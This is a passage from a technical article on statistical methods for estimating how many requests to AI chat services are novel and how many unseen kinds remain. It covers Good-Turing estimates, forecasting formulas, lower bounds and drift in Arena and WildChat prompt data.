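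A list written in advance meets the condition, but its length limits how high the expected novelty rate can be. Berend and Kontorovich prove that with K categories the expected rate after n requests is at most K/(2.718 × n). For the 30 subject areas that Hicke and Tomlinson used, that is at most 0.11% after 10,000 requests, whatever people ask for. With an unlimited number of categories, there is no such limit. For any rate of decline towards zero, however slow, there is a distribution of requests for which the expected novelty rate falls more slowly. No sample size guarantees a low novelty rate in advance, so the analyst has to count the singletons to estimate it.

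### Counting requests that have no neighbour

The same reasoning works without categories. The analyst chooses a distance d and counts the requests that have no neighbour within d among the other n − 1. Their share of the sample estimates the probability that the next request will have no neighbour within d.

Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, calls this an extended Good-Turing estimator. The distance can be any continuous measure that is the same in both directions and zero between identical texts, so 1 minus the cosine similarity works. With n requests, the mean-square error is at most 7/n, so with 10,000 requests the typical error is at most 2.6 percentage points. A slightly different calculation by Maurer gives a 95% margin of 7.8 points. Chatterjee's proof of the 7/n bound first appeared in Maurer's paper, and Chatterjee and colleagues now derive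 the bound from their general theorem.

The bound of 7/n is the same for every distribution and any number of dimensions, even though 10,000 points are very sparse in an embedding space that may have 1,536 dimensions. When the analyst removes a request from the sample, the only texts that lose their last neighbour are those within d of that request and of no other. Each request has a region of such texts, and the regions don't overlap, so together they hold at most 100% of the traffic. Removing one request therefore changes the novelty rate by at most 1/n on average, whatever the number of dimensions, so the sample without it is a good substitute for the full one.

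The neighbour version also better justifies using the singleton count when requests are linked above a similarity threshold. Such a singleton is a request with no neighbour above the threshold, so chaining does not affect the count. In the earlier example with three thresholds, 2,100 of the 10,000 requests had no link at 0.8, so the estimate of 21% has the same guarantee even if the categories are poor.

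That guarantee does not extend to f2, f3 and the larger counts. A new request can be close enough to two separate groups to merge them, so it is no longer clear which category it belongs to. Maurer notes that without fixed categories it isn't even clear how to count the times something has appeared.

### Choosing the distance

The guarantee holds for any distance, so it can't help the analyst choose one. It applies equally to the 21% rate and to the rates of 63% and 2.4% at the other two thresholds.

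The bound of 7/n also applies only to a distance chosen without looking at the result. An analyst who tries 50 distances and publishes the most striking result cannot rely on it. David Aldous conjectured that a bound of this kind holds for all distances at once, but Chatterjee and colleagues still listed this as an open problem in April 2026. An analyst who chooses a few distances in advance can divide the permitted 5% chance of error among them, but with three distances this widens Maurer's margin from 7.8 to 13.4 points. It is better to choose the distance using separate data, such as planted requests, and then use it once on the real sample.

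The same distance between two requests may also mean different things in different parts of the traffic. Chatterjee and colleagues call a fixed cut-off for DNA sequences, such as 99% similarity, invalid because it ignores how densely the data are packed. Coding requests are probably packed more densely than requests for gravestone inscriptions. Two requests about Python errors with quite different causes might have a similarity of 0.8, while two inscription requests that anyone would group together score lower.

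Their alternative is to compare a new item's nearest-neighbour distance with those of the items already collected. In a test with 200 bacterial DNA sequences, they took samples of 40 and compared distances within each sample with distances from the remaining sequences to the sample. The closest 1% of pairs lay within 0.155 inside the sample and within 0.146 between the sample and the remaining sequences, so the sample was a good guide to what counts as unusually close. The same comparison could flag an unusually distant request for a person to read. It can't measure the novelty rate, though, because if the analyst sets d so that 5% of the sample has no neighbour within d, the estimated rate will be 5% on every service.

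The right distance d, like any choice of granularity, therefore depends on the purpose of the measurement. Plotting the estimated rate against d lets each reader look up the rate at the distance that suits their purpose.

### This sample and other samples

One can estimate the probability that the next request has no neighbour in the current sample. But Maurer also proves that no method can reliably estimate, for every possible distribution, the average of that probability over all samples of the same size.

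The problem comes from rare requests that are close to everything. Suppose that a service receives thousands of specific requests for help with writing. Each has a similarity of only 0.56 to the others but 0.75 to one vague request, "help me improve this text". With a threshold of 0.7, the specific requests have no neighbours among themselves, but all of them are neighbours of the vague one. (These similarities are geometrically possible in a space with many dimensions, because 0.56 is 0.75 squared.)

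If the vague request makes up 1 in 14,400 requests, a sample of 10,000 contains it about half the time. The novelty rate is close to 0% for samples that contain it, because almost every future request then has a neighbour, and close to 100% for the others. The average over all samples is about 50%, but an analyst whose sample doesn't contain the vague request cannot know that it exists. Maurer shows that, for distributions like this, any estimate of the average has a typical error of at least about 25 percentage points in the worst case.

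This is consistent with the bound of 7/n, because in both kinds of sample the share of requests without a neighbour is close to the true rate for that sample. An analyst who finds a share of 21% in 10,000 requests can say that, given those requests, the next one has a 21% chance of having no neighbour. The result shows that the analyst cannot also conclude that a sample of 10,000 from this service typically leaves 21% of requests without a neighbour, unless they assume more about the traffic. With fixed categories, that conclusion is justified too, because one additional request can make only its own category familiar.

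Maurer relates how much the novelty rate varies between samples to the size of the largest set of requests in the sample that are all farther than d from each other but all within d of some common point. The rate varies little when this size is small compared with n. The size is at most 2 in one dimension and 5 in two, but the general limit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so for text embeddings one has to hope that the requests occupy only a small part of the space. A partial check is to remove the few requests with the most neighbours and recalculate the novelty rate. A large jump in the estimate means that it depends on a handful of vague requests.

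### Very small novelty rates

An error of one percentage point hardly matters when the novelty rate is 18%, but it is 100 times the rate itself when the rate is 0.01%. The worst-case bounds on the error shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of requests. With a million requests, Robbins's bound still allows a typical error of 0.1 percentage points. Reducing that to 0.001 points would take 10 billion requests.

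When there are few singletons, the interval from f1 and f2 is much narrower in absolute terms but wider relative to the estimate. Suppose a million requests contain 20 singletons and ten categories seen twice. The estimate is 20 per million and the margin is about 12 per million, so the rate could be anything from 8 to 32 per million. That margin is about 60% of the estimate, compared with only about 6% for the sample with 1,800 singletons.

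Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no method can guarantee every level of relative accuracy (say, within 10% of the true rate) for all distributions, however large the sample. Their proof uses services on which the categories become rare very quickly, with shares of roughly a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. They split each share after the first between two categories, giving one a quarter of it and the other three quarters. Sometimes a sample contains one category of a pair and nothing rarer. The analyst then can't tell whether the missing category is the smaller or the larger of the two, and the true novelty rate is 40% higher if it is the larger.

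Mossel and Ohannessian prove only that for every method there is some distribution on which, at arbitrarily large sample sizes, the estimate is wrong by more than one part in 10,000 with a probability of more than 1 in 10,000. They did not try to find larger values for these two numbers. Their theorem rules out a guarantee of accuracy that holds for every distribution, but it doesn't imply that estimates are usually bad.

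For such services, a larger sample does not make the Good-Turing estimate more accurate relative to the true rate, which shrinks as the sample grows. If the shares are exactly a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, a large sample contains about 1.4 singletons on average, whether it has 10,000 requests or 10 billion. The estimate therefore jumps between 0, 1/n, 2/n and 3/n from one sample to the next, and it is zero in nearly one sample in five.

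With a heavy tail, the number of singletons keeps growing with the sample, so chance fluctuations matter less and less. Mossel and Ohannessian cite earlier proofs that the relative error of f1/n shrinks towards zero for power laws and for some tails that fall faster than a power law but more slowly than repeated halving. For power-law tails, *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that essentially no other estimator can improve faster as the sample grows. The ordinary margins of error don't require a power law, but guaranteeing relative accuracy for very small rates does require an assumption about the tail. The sample can't fully confirm that assumption, because it concerns categories too rare to have appeared.

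### When there are no singletons

If f1 is zero, the estimated novelty rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. The analyst should first check whether the method could have produced singletons. A published table with a privacy floor contains none, and k-means with a few dozen clusters almost never produces any.

If singletons were possible and none turned up, the analyst can still give an upper limit on the chance that the next request is of a new kind. For samples with very few singletons, Chang and colleagues recommend an interval based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. The interval from f1 and f2 would shrink to a single point at 0% if f2 were also zero. With f1 = 0, the Poisson interval runs from 0 to 3.7/n at 95% confidence, so its upper end is 0.037% for 10,000 requests. On a service with 100 million conversations a week, that would still allow up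 to 37,000 conversations a week of kinds the analyst has never seen.

The Poisson interval is an approximation, but a fresh sample gives a limit that doesn't depend on the shape of the tail. The analyst keeps the categories from the first sample, draws m more requests and counts how many fit none of those categories. If the novelty rate were above 3/m, the chance of that count being zero would be less than 5%. So if all of 10,000 fresh requests fit the existing categories, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.03%.

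When no fresh requests are available, Maurer gives an upper limit on the novelty rate that uses the order in which requests arrived. For each of the last m requests, the analyst checks whether any earlier request in the sample is within the chosen distance. If T is the share with no such neighbour, the novelty rate is at most 2T + 8.6/m with 95% confidence. With m = 5,000 and T = 0, the limit is 0.17%. The analyst has to fix m beforehand. A large m tends to raise T, because it includes requests that had few predecessors and so were more likely to be new. T can be above zero even when there are no singletons, because a category may first appear late in the sample and then appear again.

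## Predicting how many further kinds will appear

The novelty rate describes only the next request. A provider collecting another 10,000 requests, or another million, may also want to know how many new categories they will contain. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, distinguishes this number from the total number of categories there are to discover. A provider can estimate the first fairly well from a sample if the number of further requests isn't too large, but can't estimate the total well without making assumptions.

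### The accumulation curve

An accumulation curve plots the number of distinct categories against the number of requests examined. If the analyst takes the requests in the order in which they arrived, the curve is jagged, and the same requests in another order give a different curve. The usual remedy is to average over all possible orders, which a formula does without any shuffling. If a category has x of the n requests, a random subsample of m requests misses it with probability

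(n − x choose m) / (n choose m)

Subtracting each of these probabilities from 1 and adding up the results over all categories gives the height of the curve at m. For the 20 invented requests, the curve reaches 3.9 categories after 5 requests, 6.1 after 10, 7.7 after 15 and 9 after 20.

The last step of the averaged curve is always f1/n, the Good-Turing estimate, because removing a random request loses a category only if that request was the only one in its category. In the invented sample, the curve rises by 0.25 at the last request, from 8.75 to 9. *On species richness and rarefaction* shows that the same holds for expected values, so the expected rise at any point is the chance that the request there belongs to a new category.

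So any sample with a singleton gives a curve still rising at its right-hand end. The rise proves that sampling is incomplete, but not that many categories remain. Service A from the first section has only five categories, and after 20 requests its expected curve is still rising by 0.07 categories per request.

A flat curve is just as easy to misread. It may be flat only because the categories are coarse, as when every entry on a fixed list has already appeared. It may also still be rising, since a novelty rate of 0.1% looks flat on most charts.

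Averaging also removes any effect of time. When Eriksson tested forecasting methods on messages from a social network, the errors looked completely different when the data were shuffled than when they were in their real order. An analyst should therefore plot the unshuffled curve as well.

### Heaps' law

For words in a text, the accumulation curve often follows Heaps' law, under which the number of distinct words grows as a power of the text's length, with an exponent below 1. *Zipf's and Heaps' Laws for Tokens and LLM-generated Texts* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2025) found that text from language models follows the law only within a narrow range of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. This is a reason not to use model-written requests to estimate how fast real requests diversify.

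Heaps' law follows from a power law for the shares. Suppose that the category at rank r has share C × r^(−s), with s above 1. After n requests its expected count is n × C × r^(−s), which equals 1 at rank

R = (C × n)^(1/s)

If the category at rank r has probability proportional to r^(−s), with s > 1, then the rank R at which a category is expected to appear once in a sample of n requests grows as n^(1/s). Most categories more common than the one at rank R are already in the sample. A much rarer category has a probability of being in the sample roughly equal to its expected count, and these counts add up to about R/(s − 1) over all ranks beyond R. The number of categories seen from each group grows in proportion to R, so the total number of distinct categories grows roughly as n^(1/s). The novelty rate is the slope of this curve, so it falls as n^(1/s − 1).

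*Pattern Coding Meets Censoring* (2016) quotes a theorem by Samuel Karlin that gives the missing constant. For large n, the expected number of categories is close to Γ(1 − 1/s) × R, where Γ is the gamma function. The slope is then 1/s times the number of categories divided by n. Since the slope is also f1/n, singletons should make up a constant fraction, 1/s, of the categories found.

A small difference in s matters a great deal over a long range:

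| | Novelty rate, s = 1.1 | Categories found, s = 1.1 | Novelty rate, s = 2 | Categories found, s = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sample 4 times as large | falls by 12% | 3.5 times as many | falls by 50% | 2 times as many |
| Sample 1,000 times as large | falls by 47% | 530 times as many | falls by 97% | 32 times as many |

If 10,000 requests give a novelty rate of 18%, ten million would give 9.6% with s = 1.1 and 0.6% with s = 2. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) uses the same law to estimate how many candidates an AI system must generate and check to make D distinct discoveries. That number grows as D^s, so doubling the discoveries takes about 2.1 times as many candidates with s = 1.1 and four times as many with s = 2.

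These figures depend on three assumptions. The formal derivations all seem to assume that words are drawn independently, according to *A Simple Derivation of the Heap's Law from the Generalized Zipf's Law* (Boytsov, 2017). The power law must also hold for categories that nobody has seen yet. Finally, the derivation requires s to be above 1, so it does not apply to the line that Appel and colleagues fitted to tasks on Claude.ai, where s is about 0.885.

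*Zipf's Law Leads to Heaps' Law* (Lü, Zhang and Zhou, 2010) uses a model in which the list of possible words gets longer as the text does. In that model, when s is below 1, the number of categories (here, distinct words) grows in proportion to n, so the novelty rate never falls. For a fixed distribution, *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) shows that growth is always slower than proportional in the long run. If there are infinitely many categories, growth also never stops, but it can otherwise take almost any form.

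Lü and colleagues also found that 1/s approximates the growth exponent poorly when s is close to 1. They derived a formula for finite samples by assuming that the counts in the sample itself follow the power law down to the rarest word. The formula predicted the growth exponent better than 1/s in 34 of the 35 datasets they tested, which included books and journal keywords. With s = 1.1, going from 10,000 requests to ten million multiplies the number of categories by about 380 and cuts the novelty rate by about 60% under their formula, whereas using 1/s gives 530 and 47%. The table's figures for s = 1.1 may therefore understate how much the novelty rate falls.

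### Doubling the sample

Statisticians can forecast a short way ahead without a power law. I. J. Good and G. H. Toulmin published the standard formula in 1956. If the analyst collects t times as many further requests as the sample already has, the expected number of new categories is about

t × f1 − t² × f2 + t³ × f3 − t⁴ × f4 + …

The first term is the novelty rate multiplied by the number of further requests. By itself, it overestimates how many new categories will appear, because the novelty rate falls as new categories turn up. The remaining terms correct for this.

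Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, give a short derivation. A category with an expected count of λ in the sample is absent from it with probability e^(−λ), and appears among the further requests with probability 1 − e^(−tλ). The second probability equals the series tλ − (tλ)²/2 + (tλ)³/6 − …. Multiplying the series by e^(−λ) turns each term into a power of t times the chance that the category appears exactly once, twice, three times and so on in the sample. Adding up those chances over all categories gives the expected values of f1, f2, f3 and so on, which the analyst can replace with the observed counts.

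The naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya and caught 118 species once, 74 twice and 44 three times. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years. With t = 1, the formula gives 118 − 74 + 44 − … = 75 new species.

In the sample of 10,000 requests from the previous section, f1 to f5 are 1,800, 500, 230, 130 and 85. For another 1,000 requests (t = 0.1), the formula predicts about 175 new categories. For another 10,000 (t = 1), the first five terms give

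1,800 − 500 + 230 − 130 + 85 = 1,485

If the later counts keep falling, the full sum lies between 1,400, the total after four terms, and 1,485.

Eriksson gives a margin of error for such forecasts. When t = 1, the 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the total number of categories, seen and predicted. If the 10,000 requests fall into 3,000 categories, the margin is about 130, so the forecast is roughly 1,350 to 1,620 new categories. Eriksson also proves that, for t up to 1, any other method's worst-case mean-square error is at least half as large as this method's.

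The formula needs a small change when people send several requests each. The analyst can treat each user as one draw and count how many users asked for each category. In the previous section's example with 2,500 users, only one user asked for each of 300 of the 500 categories seen twice. Counting users moves those 300 from f2 to f1, so f1 becomes 2,100 and f2 becomes 200. If the requests in every larger category came from different people, the other counts stay the same, and another 2,500 users should bring 2,085 new categories instead of 1,485. Eriksson proves that the formula remains reliable in this setting, with a typical error here of at most about 280.

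### Going beyond twice the sample

With t above 1, each power of t is larger than the last, and the formula becomes unusable. For 20,000 further requests (t = 2), the running total jumps back and forth:

| Times seen | Categories | Term | Running total | Weight | Weighted term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,800 | +3,600 | 3,600 | 0.97 | +3,488 |
| 2 | 500 | −2,000 | 1,600 | 0.81 | −1,625 |
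| 3 | 230 | +1,840 | 3,440 | 0.50 | +920 |
| 4 | 130 | −2,080 | 1,360 | 0.19 | −390 |
| 5 | 85 | +2,720 | 4,080 | 0.03 | +85 |
| Sum | | | | | 2,478 |

Neither 1,360 nor 4,080 is a plausible total. The expected novelty rate never rises as a sample grows, so 20,000 further requests should bring at least as many new categories as 10,000 would (about 1,485) and at most twice as many (about 2,970).

Later terms make the estimate even less stable. A single category seen 20 times contributes −2²⁰, or about minus one million, and one more request in that category would change its contribution to about plus two million. Chatterjee and colleagues contrast this instability with f1/n, which hardly changes when one request is removed.

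Stopping after a fixed number of terms doesn't solve the problem, because the forecast depends on where one stops. Efron and Thisted, who estimated Shakespeare's vocabulary, used weights that shrink the later terms. Orlitsky and colleagues show that this amounts to choosing the stopping point at random and averaging the results, so totals that are too high cancel those that are too low. Their own version multiplies the term for categories seen i times by the chance of at least i heads in k tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 2/(2 + t). For n = 10,000 and t = 2, their rule gives five tosses of a fair coin, which produces the weights in the table and a forecast of 2,478. Efron and Thisted's weights use a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(1 + t), and five tosses of it give a forecast of 2,351.

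Both forecasts are plausible, but the guarantee is loose. In the worst case, the bound by Orlitsky and colleagues allows a typical error of about 1,200 categories. Using the 3,000 categories seen and about 2,500 new ones in the bound lowers this to about 450. In their test on *Hamlet*, which has 31,999 words, 4,804 of them distinct, the method accurately estimated the play's vocabulary from a fifth of the text.

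An ordinary margin of error around a smoothed forecast can be badly misleading, because smoothing introduces a bias that the margin does not include. Eriksson simulated samples of about 1,000 draws from 10,000 categories that followed Zipf's law. The 95% intervals around the forecast of Orlitsky and colleagues contained the true number 77% of the time with t = 2 and less than 1% of the time with t = 5. Eriksson's new estimator reached about 95% in both cases, but it was not the most accurate on every real dataset.

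Orlitsky and colleagues also prove that their estimators work for t up to the order of log n, and that no estimator can do better for every distribution. A method that could predict much further ahead could also be used to estimate the total number of categories, which earlier work had shown to need more data. The natural logarithm is 9.2 for 10,000 requests and 13.8 for a million, so a sample 100 times as large extends the range, relative to sample size, by only half. The actual limits may differ from these logarithms by a constant factor, which the theorem doesn't specify. The theorem also measures errors against the number of further requests, so a prediction that is off by 2,000 categories over 20,000 further requests has an error of only 10%, even if the true number of new categories is 2,500.

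In practice, the range of extrapolation is similar or shorter. Schmitz and Rahmann report that ecologists usually extrapolate to two or three times the sample size, and that the best methods they tested remained accurate up to about ten times. An analyst can test extrapolation to three times the sample size by using the first third of the requests to predict how many new categories the rest contain.

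Going further requires an assumption about the tail. Favaro and Naulet (2021), in *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations*, assume a power law, and Eriksson simplifies their approach. If D is the number of categories seen, the forecast is

D × ((1 + t)^(f1/D) − 1)

The exponent is the fraction of categories that are singletons, which under a power law estimates 1/s. Here it is 1,800/3,000, or 0.6.

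| Further requests | Good-Toulmin, five terms | Smoothed | Power law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 1,485 | – | 1,550 |
| 20,000 | 4,080 | 2,478 | 2,800 |
| 990,000 | unusable | beyond its range | 44,500 |

The last forecast is sensitive to the exponent. It would be 35,000 with an exponent of 0.55 and 57,000 with 0.65. Eriksson found that power-law methods were not consistently better than the others on real data, even at large t, where theory favours them. Their accuracy probably depends on how well a power law describes the data.

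### Bounding the total

The total number of categories has a lower bound that uses only f1 and f2. The statistician Anne Chao showed that the expected number of unseen categories is at least about

f1² / (2 × f2)

For the 10,000 requests this is 1,800²/1,000, or 3,240. Together with the 3,000 categories already seen, the service has at least about 6,240.

The expected number of unseen categories is the sum of e^(−λ) over all categories, where λ is again a category's expected count. The expected f1 is the sum of λe^(−λ), and twice the expected f2 is the sum of λ²e^(−λ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the second sum is at most the product of the first and third, which gives the bound. The two sides are equal when all categories are equally common. The more the categories differ in frequency, the further the true number can be above the bound.

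*Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* gives a version for when f2 is zero, which replaces the fraction with f1(f1 − 1)/2. It also multiplies both versions by (n − 1)/n, which makes no practical difference in a large sample. Errors in the data can seriously inflate the lower bound, because the formula squares the number of singletons, including false ones. If a tenth of the 1,800 singletons are really misfiled members of large categories, correcting them reduces the bound from 3,240 to about 2,620.

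Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the number of classes*, show that Chao's bound is the first in a series of bounds. Each later bound uses two more counts and is closer to the true number, but varies more from sample to sample. The second, which uses f1 to f4, gives about 5,050 unseen categories for the 10,000 requests.

The sample can't give an upper bound on the total number of kinds. Suppose the service also receives a million extremely rare kinds of request, which together make up 1 in 10,000 of its traffic. On average, only one of them would appear in the sample. That would raise f1 from 1,800 to 1,801 and Chao's bound from 3,240 to 3,244, while the true total would be a million higher. The sample would look the same if a billion kinds shared that traffic, so it can't rule them out.

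Mao and Lindsay prove that any method for computing a 95% upper limit on the total number of categories, if it is valid for every distribution, must often give infinity. If the sample contains about half of all categories, the method must give infinity at least 60% of the time. They quote Good's view that one can usually estimate "only an appropriate lower bound" because there may well be "a very large number of extremely rare species".

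Many estimators give a single figure for the total number of kinds. A 1993 survey by John Bunge and Michael Fitzpatrick had 180 references, according to Chatterjee and colleagues. Their results on the same data can differ widely. Mao and Lindsay applied several estimators to 2,586 gene fragments from 1,825 different genes. Chao's bound gave about 4,060 unseen genes, two other published estimators gave about 2,270 and 8,140, and a third gave a negative number. *Saved in translation*, a study of lost medieval literature, uses Chao's bound on the grounds that a reliable lower bound is more useful than an inaccurate estimate, which seems right for requests to language models too.

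An upper bound on the number of categories requires outside information about how rare a category can be. If every category accounted for at least 1 in 100,000 requests, there could be at most 100,000 categories. But nobody knows such a minimum for what people ask chatbots.

### Growth rates in Bayesian models

Bayesian statisticians supply the missing information with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible distributions of requests. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* (2022) reviews this approach. Two common priors, the Dirichlet process and the Pitman–Yor process, differ mainly in how quickly new categories appear.

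Under a Dirichlet process, the chance that the next request is new after n requests is

θ / (θ + n)

where θ is a positive number that the analyst chooses or fits. The number of categories already found doesn't affect this chance. The expected number of categories is about θ × ln(1 + n/θ), so it grows only logarithmically.

A Pitman–Yor process has a second parameter, d, between 0 and 1. If the sample contains D categories, the chance is

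(θ + d × D) / (θ + n)

Each new category now makes further new ones more likely, and the number of categories grows roughly as n^d. This is Heaps' law with d in place of 1/s. Setting d to 0 gives the Dirichlet process.

Both models can match the 3,000 categories in the sample. For the Dirichlet process this requires a θ of about 1,450. For the Pitman–Yor process, θ = 0 and d = 0.6 also match the 1,800 singletons.

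| | Dirichlet process | Pitman–Yor process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty rate after 10,000 requests | 13% | 18% |
| New categories in the next 10,000 | 910 | 1,550 |
| New categories in the next 990,000 | 6,500 | 44,500 |
| Novelty rate after 1,000,000 requests | 0.15% | 2.9% |

In this case the Pitman–Yor process fits the sample better, because the Dirichlet process predicts only about 1,270 singletons and far fewer new categories than the Good-Toulmin formula does. But two priors can fit a sample equally well and still give different predictions about rarer categories. Chatterjee and colleagues expect the choice of prior to matter much more for long forecasts than for the novelty rate. A narrow interval from a Bayesian model of a million requests may therefore mostly reflect the growth rate the analyst assumed.

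### What "the tail never ends" would require

A tail that literally never ends has infinitely many categories, each with some chance of appearing. The Dirichlet and Pitman–Yor processes above both assume this, so fitting either one can't be evidence for it.

No finite sample can be evidence that the list of categories is endless. Suppose we shorten an endless list by removing the rarest categories, which together make up one request in a million. A sample of 10,000 requests contains any of the removed categories at most 1% of the time. The rest of the time, the shortened list produces exactly the same sample as the endless one. If the shares follow a power law with s = 2, the shortened list has about 600,000 categories. The same argument works for a larger sample, with a longer finite list.

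A simulation in *Verifying Heaps' law using Google Books Ngram data* (2016) shows that a finite vocabulary can grow like an infinite one over a long stretch of text. It used a list of 3.97 million words whose frequencies follow a power law with exponent s. The growth exponent stayed almost constant near 1/s, the value for an infinite vocabulary, and fell towards zero only in much longer texts, as the words ran out.

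An endless tail of categories could also be unimportant. If each category is half as common as the one before, as in an example from the previous section, a million requests contain only about 20 of the infinitely many categories.

If every prompt has a maximum length, there are only finitely many different prompts, so the tail can't literally be endless. People who say that it never ends presumably mean that new kinds will keep arriving at a noticeable rate for as long as the service runs. To test that, they have to specify a rate, a number of requests and a granularity, for example that the novelty rate at a similarity threshold of 0.8 will still be above 1% after a million requests. For the sample of 10,000, the Pitman–Yor process predicts that the rate will still be above 1%, while the Dirichlet process predicts that it won't. A million requests is 100 times the sample, far beyond the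 range in which forecasts work without assumptions about the tail, so finding out which prediction is right requires collecting many more requests and counting the singletons again.

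## Telling rare requests from changing traffic

What people ask for can change while an analyst collects more requests. A service may keep receiving requests unlike any in the sample because the sample was too small to include many of the rare kinds. *Drift*, a change over time in the distribution that requests come from, can also produce them. The Good-Turing estimate and the forecasts in the previous section account only for rare kinds, so an analyst who sees a steady flow of new requests still has to find out how much of it is due to drift.

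### Arena's count of new prompts

Dunlap, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *How Many User Prompts are New?*, counted new prompts on Arena using 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. They embedded each prompt with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and found its highest cosine similarity to any earlier prompt, then to any prompt at least a day older, and then to any at least a week older. They counted a prompt as a duplicate if the similarity was 0.7 or more.

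About 75% of each day's prompts had no duplicate on any previous day. By the same measure, fewer than 1% of prompts matched a question in a widely used benchmark. This was reassuring for Arena, because a model tuned to those benchmarks would have an advantage on the site if many prompts matched them.

Greetings such as "hi", in various languages, made up 2.1% of the data. Many other duplicates were test questions that models tend to get wrong, such as how many r's are in "strawberry" or whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Others came from people who sent a prompt, voted, and then sent the same prompt to two new models.

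Dunlap and colleagues give conflicting figures for how many prompts are duplicates, including repeats of prompts from earlier the same day. They first write that 65% of prompts "have been previously seen", but then write that removing same-day repeats by the same user raises the share of unique prompts "from 65% to 80%". Their other numbers fit better with 65% being the unique share. They attribute 60% of the duplicates to the same user, so if 65% of prompts are unique and 35% are duplicates, 21% are repeats by the same user. Removing those leaves 65 unique prompts out of every 79, or 82%, which is close to the reported 80%. If 65% were duplicates, the same calculation would give 35 out of 61, or 57%.

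### Is 70–80% an equilibrium?

The share of new prompts starts at 100%, because the first prompt has nothing to match, and falls as earlier prompts accumulate. Dunlap and colleagues found that it settled at around 70–80%. They call this an "equilibrium" and expect Arena to keep producing new prompts at that rate.

Such an equilibrium is impossible with a fixed distribution, because the expected novelty rate keeps falling towards zero as earlier prompts accumulate.

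The novelty rate can fall far too slowly to see, though. If the kinds of prompt follow a power law with exponent s, the rate falls as n^(1/s − 1), as the previous section showed. With s = 1.03 and the same number of prompts every month, the expected rate is about 78% at the end of May and 74% at the end of December, both within the range that Dunlap and colleagues report. After another ten years with the same number of prompts every month, it would still be about 68%. With s = 1.2, the rate would lose 29% of its value between the end of May and the end of December, and the fall would be visible on the chart.

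A power law isn't needed for this either. If a quarter of Arena's prompts were of a few common kinds and the rest were spread evenly over 100 million rare ones, the novelty rate would quickly drop to 75% and would still be 74.8% after 355,575 prompts.

Drift in what people ask about could also keep the share of new prompts flat. If people stop asking about a topic after about two months, older prompts rarely match new ones, so only the last two months of prompts matter for finding duplicates. As long as Arena's traffic doesn't grow, the number of prompts in that two-month window stays the same, and so does the share of new prompts. Drift could keep the share flat forever, but a fixed distribution could not, so a true equilibrium would be evidence that the mix of requests is changing.

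Arena's traffic changed during these months. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the site's rankings, found that the share of prompts in Russian rose from 8.8% in April 2024 to 15.7% in December. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A question that is common in English may count as new when someone first asks it in Russian if the embedding model matches texts poorly across languages.

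The audit also counted repeats in 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025. Of the prompts sent in December, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January, and 9% reappeared with a similarity above 0.95. These shares are much lower than the roughly 25% of prompts that had a duplicate on an earlier day in Arena's own study, but the audit used a different embedding model and a much stricter similarity cut-off (0.95 rather than 0.7). The audit also measured the share of December's prompts that returned, whereas Dunlap and colleagues measured the share of incoming prompts that had been sent before. A greeting sent a thousand times in January would add a thousand to Dunlap and colleagues' count of repeats but might add only one to the audit's.

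An analyst can separate a heavy tail from drift by comparing the same prompts with earlier sets of equal size but different ages. For example, one could look for duplicates of Arena's December prompts among 40,000 prompts from November, then 40,000 from August, then 40,000 from May. If the distribution is fixed, the share without a duplicate should be the same each time, say 80%. If it rises from 80% with the November set to 88% with the May set, the traffic has drifted. Dunlap and colleagues report no such comparison, so their flat line is consistent with either a heavy tail or drift.

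Google has published a similar figure for much longer. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022), Google said that 25% of searches were new to it in 2007, 15% in 2013 and still 15% in 2022. Search Engine Land's *Google reaffirms 15% of searches are new, never been searched before* notes that Google handles trillions of searches a year, so its stock of old queries must have grown enormously between 2013 and 2022. The steady 15% could come from a very heavy tail of rare queries, from searches about news and new products, or from Google repeating a round number.

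### Drift in WildChat

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared real prompts from different periods with a baseline that has no time order. They sorted the English opening prompts from WildChat's first release by date, split them into 12 periods, and compared samples of 1,000 prompts. Their main measure, MAUVE, groups embeddings and compares how often each group occurs in the two samples. It is close to 1 when the samples are alike and close to 0 when they are very different.

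Samples of WildChat traffic from different periods scored 0.54 on average, while 72 pairs of samples drawn at random from the whole dataset scored 0.96. The scores also dropped as the gap between the periods grew. Chance differences between samples can't explain this, so the traffic changed over time.

A MAUVE score can be low because old kinds of request became more or less common, even if no new kinds arrived. Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of prompts from different periods and noticed that later prompts tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions, which suggests that part of the change was in how people ask rather than what they ask for.

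A few heavy users can also produce much of the drift. Seegmiller and Preum's example of a later prompt is a template that asks the model to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Hicke and Tomlinson found a Midjourney template of this kind 145,547 times in the larger WildChat-4.8M, where it makes up 4.55% of the conversations. The ten most common templates together make up more than 15%. Repeating the comparison without templates would help show whether people's interests have changed.

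The drift had a modest effect on the models that Seegmiller and Preum trained. Models trained on older prompts won 37% of comparisons and lost 44% against models whose training data ran up to the test period.

### Weekends and tax deadlines

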